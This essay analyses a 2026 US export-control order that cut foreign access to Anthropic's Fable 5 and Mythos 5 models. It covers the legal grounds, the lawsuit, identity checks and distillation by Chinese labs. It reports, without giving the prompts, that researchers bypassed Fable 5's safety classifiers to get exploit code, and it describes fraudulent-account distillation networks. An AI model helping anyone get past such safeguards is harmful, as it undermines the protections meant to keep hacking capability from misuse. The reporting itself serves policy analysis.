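Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that appeared to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

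The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce allowed 90 minutes to comply. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every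 minute, still got a reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59. Anthropic therefore either missed the deadline or had longer than 90 minutes.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day afterwards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that on the Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

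On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations while it discussed with the government who else should have access. That may be why S&P Global (2026) called the change a partial reversal.

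In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Lutnick's second letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

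An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary early-access scheme and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The bargain therefore resembles the key-recovery policy of 1996, when the administration used its power over exports to obtain a feature it had no power to require. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

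### What the two sides dispute

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the officials who publicly defended the order offered no technical evidence against them.

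It is also unclear what prompted the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported warnings from Amazon and other companies. Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If these accounts are right, weak safeguards are unlikely to have been the only concern.

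Some commentators suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of its models. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials could have singled out Anthropic because they were hostile to the company, or because they were acting on the one report they had.

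Accounts also differ on whether the order covered permanent residents. The better reading is that it did not, because that reading comes from sources written after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review reports that the letter relied on the EAR's definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents, and Mayer Brown also describes the order as covering foreign persons. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", which in ordinary speech includes a German with a green card, and early legal commentary used similar words. The difference had no practical effect while the models were off for everyone, but it would matter to a provider working out whom to exclude.

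### Section 4817 and emerging technology

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The expert presumably meant the power to act by letter, since BIS also writes ordinary rules under the section. BIS had sent one such rule to the White House budget office for review eight days earlier, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

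The section expressly allows interim controls that consist of telling a person that a licence is required, so the use of a letter is not the problem. But it applies these controls to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In that process, officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, whether controls would hold back its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread.

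Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process before he restricted the models, and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In a partial answer in July, Kessler said there had been no interagency review. He said the law did not require one, because a letter of this kind does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application may need. Kessler thus explained how BIS normally sends letters, but not how the two models became an identified emerging technology. Commerce could cite its 2018 request for public comment on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that request covered a whole field, which falls well short of identifying two products.

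The section also requires a "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Model weights fit this definition reasonably well, because nobody can run the model without them. It is harder to say what item a complete hosted model is information for, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name any item that the two models were needed to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before models like Claude existed.

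If Fable 5 is an emerging technology, section 4817 lets Commerce control its export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce would still have to show that answering a user's question is one of these.

### Section 744.22 and foreign military intelligence

Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared such users could deploy the models.

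The fear was reasonable, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the finding a factual basis. Section 744.22 also covers any item subject to the EAR, so using it does not require the identification process of section 4817.

The scope of the order is much harder to justify. A risk of diversion can support a licence requirement for sales to third countries, since diversion often means buying through a friendly country. For example, an intelligence officer in Moscow could use an account opened in Portugal. But the section refers to specific exports, and Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in the world and did not identify any military-intelligence use. Commerce's earlier letters were much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations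 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes a fairly regular practice of restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

Commerce had a narrower rule that fits a service better. Since January 2021, the EAR have also restricted Americans' support for military-intelligence users in China and other countries of concern, according to a letter from Sen. Wyden's office. Support can be a service, so BIS wouldn't have to show that use of a hosted model is an export. It could forbid Anthropic from serving a Chinese intelligence agency, or a front company that Anthropic knew was working for one, but it could not use the rule to cut off ordinary foreign users.

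### Does the user receive anything that the EAR control?

The user of a hosted model never receives the model, so Commerce can treat the access as an export only if the user receives something else.

Giving a foreign person access to a hosted model might export the model's ability, which a rival can partly copy through distillation. An essay in the Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will argue that this risk makes access equivalent to a release. The essay responds that BIS left object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though a specialist can reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it's hard to see why distillation should make model access one.

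This comparison is good but not perfect. Distillation may be more practical than reconstructing source code, but it takes a massive number of queries. The risk of distillation might support a licence requirement for customers who send that many, but it is a poor reason to block a single query.

There is a stronger case that the model's answers are exports. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, it may be technology, and a provider that sends it to a foreign person has plainly released it. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR arguably cover such answers. But this theory covers only some answers, because most of what people ask an AI model has nothing to do with controlled items. Lutnick's order also applied to the models by name and did not mention particular outputs, most of which did not exist yet. To justify a ban on all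 foreign access, Rozenshtein writes, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

Not all export lawyers think the government was wrong. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive if officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners hacking abilities, because they could stop the release first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a sensible way to handle an emergency and would explain why the order was broad and short-lived, but it assumes that there was a release to stop.

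BIS's own advice on cloud computing is the main obstacle to that assumption. In 2009 it said that renting out computing capacity is not an export. In 2011 it concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter of the data that customers put on its servers, so the provider does not make a deemed export if a foreign administrator on its staff sees that data. In 2014 it said that a customer who uses a program on an American server has not received an export of software. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on all three opinions, and that the opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

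The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case, because the customer was using the supplier's program, not just its computers. If a foreign government agency can use an encryption product on a server in Virginia without receiving software, a foreign student can presumably do the same with Fable 5. The opinion doesn't rule out exports of technology, so it doesn't refute the theory about individual answers. BIS may also change its interpretation. But a company that followed the published advice on 11 June could not have known that Commerce would take the opposite view the next day.

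Harvard Law Review suggests another defence. The EAR do not cover software that its maker has published, and hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. But Anthropic gave people access to the software without distributing it. It could still argue that if giving access counts as handing over the model, then giving everyone access counts as publishing it.

### The bill that would settle the question

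U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS the power that Lutnick assumed he had. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". This would include a foreign engineer in Texas who uses a model on a server in Virginia. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

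The bill would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act in dozens of places, including section 4813(a)(15), which covers notices telling a company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown infers that the House did not think Commerce already had authority over remote access. The inference is fair but limited, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot change the meaning of a 2018 statute, and a bill can also confirm a power that somebody doubts. Here, however, the agency itself doubted that it had the power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the research group IAPS, says that BIS does not interpret its powers to cover cloud services.

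Congress was mainly thinking of chips when it wrote the bill. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in other countries, and IAPS estimates that this could increase China's access to computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. But the bill covers any item subject to American jurisdiction, so it could apply to AI models too.

The bill is not law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring. But PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* tracker still showed the House bill in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

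### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion mainly argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions.

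Legion had good reason to argue that Lutnick acted outside the statutes altogether. Congress exempted most of Commerce's work under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Philip Karn faced a similar obstacle when he challenged the encryption rules.

Legion also argues in its complaint that a model's outputs are "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law protects from sanctions. Section 4813(b) of the Export Control Reform Act bars Commerce from controlling exports of items that the emergency-powers law protects, so Legion can make this argument even though Harvard Law Review says that the EAR lack this limit. Legion would still have to persuade a judge that paid access to a model is more like a book than a service. The protection also does not cover some materials that the government controls on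 national security grounds.

Nothing has been reported in the case since Legion filed its complaint, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. It used that argument successfully against Bernstein after relaxing the encryption rules. Legion can reply that Lutnick kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, and that Kessler has since described the power as ready for use. But a judge may want to see a more specific threat.

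### Are a model's answers protected speech?

The encryption cases give Anthropic or its customers some support for a First Amendment argument. Most of what Fable 5 writes is ordinary prose, which anyone can read. If source code is protected speech, as the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger*, it would be odd to deny protection to a readable explanation of the same program just because a machine wrote it.

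However, the cases concerned people who wanted to publish their own work. Nobody at Anthropic writes a typical answer or sees it before the user does. A court would have to decide whether the speech belongs to the company that trained the model or the user who asked the question, or whether the user's right to receive information is the stronger claim. Americans have that right, but foreigners abroad generally can't rely on the First Amendment. The order restricted foreign users, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups.

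The government's best reply is the argument that worked against Karn. Commerce could say it was restricting a tool's ability to find software flaws, not the ideas in the tool's answers. This argument would be stronger for model weights, which nobody reads to learn an idea, than for a written explanation of a flaw.

Under the test in *Junger*, the government would then have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm directly and materially. The dispute about the bypass would matter most here. If eight other models can write the same exploit code, and foreigners can still use them, withholding Fable 5 does little to reduce that harm. The government could answer that it feared the next bypass might unlock capabilities that only Mythos 5 has. A judge would probably give that prediction some weight but want evidence for it.

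Lutnick's order also resembled the prior restraint that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. It required permission before any communication and set no public standard for granting that permission. The encryption rules at least applied to everyone and specified what applicants had to submit.

None of these decisions would bind the court hearing Legion's case, or a court in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. All three were about source code, not a program that a company runs for its users. They would therefore be more useful for challenging a rule that stopped someone from publishing or explaining particular information than for challenging a licence requirement for a commercial service.

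### Controlling the weights or the chips instead

The government has tried two other ways to restrict foreign access to advanced AI, and neither depends on calling a user's question an export.

In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list under entry 4E091, as part of a larger rule on AI and chips. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, except those whose weights were already public. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, or to give foreign employees access to them. Foreign customers could still have used the hosted model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the rule. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

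BIS formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The regulations therefore no longer list the part of a hosted model that best fits the legal definition of technology, but BIS could still restrict a particular company's weights by letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary list entry based on what a model can do, so that every developer would know which models were restricted. This would answer the complaint that Commerce singled out Anthropic, but listing a model would not by itself make using it an export.

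The rule that removed the weights entry also created a control on remote computing, in section 744.24 of the EAR. Suppliers need a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

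The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to operate as a unit, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. The rule also applies to a data centre that starts serving a covered company after receiving the chips.

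BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on chip shipments. The legal basis is much more conventional than the June order's. A chip is a physical item that somebody ships, and the EAR have long made some licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. BIS can require a licence for the chips, so it does not need to claim that a Chinese company in Shanghai receives an export when it rents a computer in Malaysia.

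The rule comes closest to regulating the service itself when it applies to data centres that already have their chips. Operators that were serving covered companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In effect, BIS is using these operators' need for more chips to control how they use the chips they already have.

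The headquarters test is also easier to apply than a nationality test. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces it to a chip rule of November 2023. Employees' citizenship is irrelevant under the test, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, but a French bank with a Chinese employee does not. A data centre that rents out hundreds of chips usually has a contract with its customer and can ask who owns the customer, much as suppliers of encryption could check that a buyer was a bank.

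The table compares the four measures.

| Measure | What it restricts | Whose identity matters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Any access to two hosted models | Each user | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items that could pose a serious risk | Each user | Passed by the House; in a Senate committee at the last report |
| Weights entry, 4E091 | Transfers of unpublished weights | Whoever receives the weights | Removed on 19 November 2026 |
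| Data-centre rule, section 744.24 | Supply of advanced chips to data centres that serve certain companies | The customer company and its ultimate parent | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The data-centre rule would not have done what Lutnick wanted in June. It concerns customers who need hundreds of chips, for example to train their own model, while someone looking for a software flaw may need only a few good answers. It also applies only if chips are shipped or transferred outside the United States. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes it as covering "certain foreign data center activities". The rule appears not to cover a model that runs on chips bought and installed in Virginia, even if every user is in Shanghai.

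## Can a provider tell who its users are and where they are?

An AI company can usually see which country a connection appears to come from, and it can ask for an identity document. It can rarely be sure whether a user is a foreign person under the EAR or who is using a business's account. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their checks in 2026, partly to enforce their own bans on customers in China and some other countries. The evidence so far suggests that light users often get past such checks, and that heavy, organised users are easier to spot but keep coming back.

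### Four tests that can disagree

A restriction on foreign users can depend on the person's location or nationality, where the payment comes from, or who owns the company that holds the account.

| Test | What the provider sees | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | The internet address of the connection | The country where the traffic enters the public internet | Users who relay their traffic through another country |
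| Billing country | The billing address and the country that issued the card | Where the payer banks | Borrowed cards, people living abroad, free accounts |
| Citizenship | An identity document and perhaps a selfie | The holder's name and, on a passport, one nationality | Other nationalities, permanent residency, anyone who uses the account later |
| Ownership | The company's name, address and registration number | That the company exists and where it is registered | Owners further up the chain, and the people who use the account |

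Neither of the first two tests establishes citizenship. An Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas has an American internet address and probably an American bank card, but the June order treated her as a foreign person. A location check would block an American colleague visiting Shanghai, even though he is not a foreign person.

Network location is the easiest test, because every connection carries an IP address. Just Security points out that users can falsify their location and hide their identity, and that restricted users have a strong incentive to do so. Sites that offered encryption programs to Americans in the 1990s had the same problem.

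Payment details are harder to fake but don't show where the customer is. Anthropic tells customers to use a billing address that matches the card's country and is in a supported location. Yet by October 2026 its payment page offered UnionPay, a Chinese card network, and let some users choose China as their billing country, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans. Claude was still unavailable in mainland China, so the option presumably serves Chinese cardholders who live elsewhere.

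A provider needs documents to check a user's citizenship, and often more than one. A Chinese passport doesn't show whether its holder also has a green card, and a green card holder doesn't count as a foreign person. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. To apply the June order properly, Anthropic would have had to ask its American users for proof of status too.

Ownership can be hard to trace and hard to define, so a provider has to find the owners and also choose how to measure their ownership. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the firm, but following the majority owner at each step gives it control.

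### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic allows people to use Claude.ai only while they are physically in a supported location, and requires a phone number from one to log in (*I don't have a phone number from a supported location*). It lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*).

Anthropic added identity checks later, in April 2026, and they apply only to some users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for them when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. The user shows a government photo ID to the camera and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but refuses photocopies and digital IDs. Users who fail can try again and then ask for help.

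OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an ID from a supported country, which rules out a Chinese passport. But it accepts residence permits and American work permits, so a Chinese citizen living in the United States could presumably qualify. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Staff cannot override a refusal, though a user who fails keeps their existing access.

OpenAI uses stricter checks for its most sensitive tools. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, to users it had vetted. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Since 1 September individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*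 reports. After any identity check, somebody else may still use the account. The passkey helps prevent this by making a stolen password useless, but it can't stop a verified member from asking questions on another person's behalf.

Anthropic had already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it said some of them "continue accessing our services" through subsidiaries in other countries, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. In September 2025, it therefore extended the ban to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that the ban includes their overseas operations. When Anthropic verifies a business, it asks for the legal name, address and registration number, plus photo ID from the person acting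 for it. OpenAI may also compare a company's details with official business or tax records.

Ten months later the Financial Times found that large Chinese companies were still using Claude. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) names Ant Financial, a payments company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds ByteDance, which created TikTok, and says the companies allegedly got access through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's. Anthropic apparently had trouble connecting particular accounts to ByteDance.

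Anthropic's updated policy, in force since 12 November 2026, still depends on location and ownership, not citizenship. The distinction is less clear in practice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes one user who passed a check on 31 October, faced another on 12 November and lost the account. Some people who showed Chinese passports kept their access and others didn't. These reports come from the users themselves, who may have left out evidence Anthropic had about their location.

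### One account, many people

Many people use a model without having an account with its provider. Their employer, or a company whose software they use, connects its own systems to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests. The provider sees the company's server and payments, but it normally has no direct way to tell whether a request came from a lawyer in Ohio or a contractor in Manila.

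After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to find every internal tool, sales platform and coding program that could call the two models, and to work out which foreign employees could reach them. The firm warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have given foreign staff access to Fable 5 without deciding to.

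Only the business customer can sort these users by nationality. A provider can require the customer to do this by contract, but must then rely on the customer's honesty and diligence, much as Commerce relies on employers to apply the deemed-export rule.

A dishonest intermediary makes users even harder to identify. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their customers' prompts to Claude and pass off the replies as their own. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* says some of the prompts contained sensitive military and government data. If the accusation is right, some restricted users reached Claude without trying to.

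### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it

The best measurement of how well a location check works comes from a study of scientific writing. Early users of ChatGPT needed an internet address and a telephone number in a country OpenAI permitted, which excluded China, Russia and Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether scientists in excluded countries used ChatGPT less.

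The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journals publish them. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's launch, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT overused certain words at the time, such as "delve" and "intricate". The classifier did better than two widely used detectors, including on 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI.

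The team collected about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine and a sample of 106,000 from arXiv, which covers fields such as physics and computer science. The preprints dated from 2019 to March 2024. The team counted a paper as restricted only if none of its authors had legal access. The table shows how much more often the classifier detected ChatGPT in restricted papers, after adjusting for field and month.

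| Period | Biology and medicine | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | No difference | 2.1 percentage points lower, not statistically significant |
| Whole period after the launch | 7.9 points higher | 2.2 points higher |

By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. False alarms can't explain the gap, because the classifier wrongly detected ChatGPT in 2 to 4.5 percent of preprints from before its launch, and no more often on average in restricted countries.

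Chinese alternatives do not explain the gap well either. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, did not open its Ernie Bot to the general public until the end of August 2023, after the gap had appeared. In the first two months, ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public.

Differences in demand are a more serious problem for the study. Scientists who don't write English easily have more use for ChatGPT, so Chinese use might have been higher without the restriction. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. In the early period, use was about the same in countries with and without legal access. Over the whole period, it was 2.2 points higher in the countries without legal access. This makes it less likely that higher demand hid a large effect of the restriction, but Chinese biologists may still want more help than Korean ones.

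The study is strong evidence that the restriction did not keep use low among scientists, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Scientists are also unusually able and motivated to get around it. The results cover the checks used in 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI began blocking more traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. Nobody has published a comparable study of document checks.

### Resold accounts and wrongful bans

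Most of the more recent figures come from Anthropic, and they measure enforcement rather than evasion. Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and, according to its Transparency Hub, 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation, and the increase could come from more users, more fraud or stricter enforcement.

A ban does not show that Anthropic knew where the user was. 袁 describes a man in mainland China who had used Claude for more than a year, at first only in English because he feared discovery. When Anthropic closed his account, it said he appeared to be under 18.

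Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. From July to December 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the appeals. In the following six months, it received 398,000 and reversed 42,000, or nearly 11 percent. Those 42,000 reversals equal 0.4 percent of the accounts banned in the same six months, but the error rate may be higher because many people with a good case may never appeal.

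The trade in resold access is large enough that some sellers have offices. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. In October, three months after news that Anthropic was tightening enforcement, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that the market had grown rapidly.

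Anthropic has also disclosed that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which 袁 puts at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. This is a poor estimate of sales to restricted countries, since it includes customers who broke other rules and leaves out those Anthropic never caught. But the revenue gives the company a financial reason to be lenient. The company warns that tighter enforcement could affect its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*.

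### A hypothetical check on 10 million accounts

Even an accurate check can refuse more lawful users than restricted ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 1 percent of them, or 100,000, belong to restricted users. If its check refuses 95 percent of the restricted accounts and 2 percent of the others, it refuses 95,000 restricted accounts and 198,000 lawful ones, and lets 5,000 restricted accounts through.

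In general, with N accounts, a restricted share p, a catch rate c and a wrongful-refusal rate w:

- restricted accounts let through = N × p × (1 − c)
- lawful accounts refused = N × (1 − p) × w

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Restricted accounts let through | Lawful accounts refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
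| Starting case | 5,000 | 198,000 | 32% |
| Check catches 99% | 1,000 | 198,000 | 33% |
| Check catches 50% | 50,000 | 198,000 | 20% |
| Check wrongly refuses 0.2% | 5,000 | 19,800 | 83% |
| 0.1% of accounts are restricted | 500 | 199,800 | 5% |
| 60% of accounts are restricted | 300,000 | 80,000 | 99% |

When restricted users are rare, the wrongful-refusal rate matters most to lawful users. In the starting case, wrongful refusals outnumber correct ones whenever that rate is above about 0.96 percent. Catching more restricted users barely changes the share of refusals that are wrongful.

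The last row is closer to the June order, which covered every foreign person in the world. Nearly all the refusals are correct, but 300,000 restricted accounts still get through. Because civil liability is strict, the provider could face a penalty for each of those accounts, a risk it can avoid by switching the models off for everyone.

A provider can reduce wrongful refusals by asking users flagged by the first check for documents before refusing them. If that check flags 293,000 accounts and 90 percent of the lawful users among them then prove their status, wrongful refusals fall to 19,800. But if 20 percent of the flagged restricted users also pass, perhaps with somebody else's documents, the number of restricted users let through rises from 5,000 to 24,000.

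The example also counts accounts rather than people, so if a few hundred of the 5,000 missed accounts belong to resellers, those could serve far more restricted users than the rest combined. The real rates are unknown. By 12 November, Anthropic had published no totals for its identity checks or the account closures that followed.

### Can a leaky check limit heavy use?

Defenders of access limits can reply that a check can be useful even if some students get past it with a borrowed telephone number. A laboratory that wants millions of answers needs many accounts and ways to pay for them, and those accounts tend to behave alike, which can help the provider detect them.

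There is good evidence for the detection part of this argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese laboratories that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for a busy programmer. Patterns across the accounts exposed them. Some shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and discovered the campaign by MiniMax, another of the laboratories, while it was still running.

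The evidence that detection reduced the total is much weaker. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic acknowledges that resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic can report only the campaigns it found, and it has not estimated how much more the laboratories would have taken without its checks.

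Requiring documents could make such networks more expensive. Under OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person, a network of 20,000 verified accounts would need 20,000 people's documents. But OpenAI asks for verification only for some products and has not published any results.

The ChatGPT study measured whether scientists used the model at all, and polishing an abstract takes a single request, so the study does not contradict the defenders. A check could fail completely by that measure and still make it harder to send a million requests. Such a check would do less to stop a hacker who needs only a few answers.

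## Does withholding access keep an AI capability from spreading?

Withholding a hosted AI model from foreigners can slow the spread of its capabilities, but evidence from 2026 suggests a delay of months, and almost no delay for people who need only a few answers. Strong encryption spread abroad through copies of finished programs, whereas a hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Anyone denied access therefore has to borrow an account, copy the model's abilities from its answers, steal its weights, or wait for someone to build an equivalent.

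### Measuring the delay

The gain from a control is the time at which a restricted party gets a capability with the control in place, minus the time at which it would have got it without the control. Both times depend on the fastest route open to that party. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the months in which each route would deliver the capability, then

gain = min(t₁, t₂, …) with the control − min(t₁, t₂, …) without it

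Suppose that in month 0 a company releases a hosted model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the government bars a foreign hacking group from using it. All figures in this example are invented.

| Route | Month without the control | Month with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 0 | Closed |
| Resold account | 0 | 1 |
| Distilled copy | 5 | 7 |
| Open-weight rival | 6 | 6 |
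| The group's own model | 24 | 24 |

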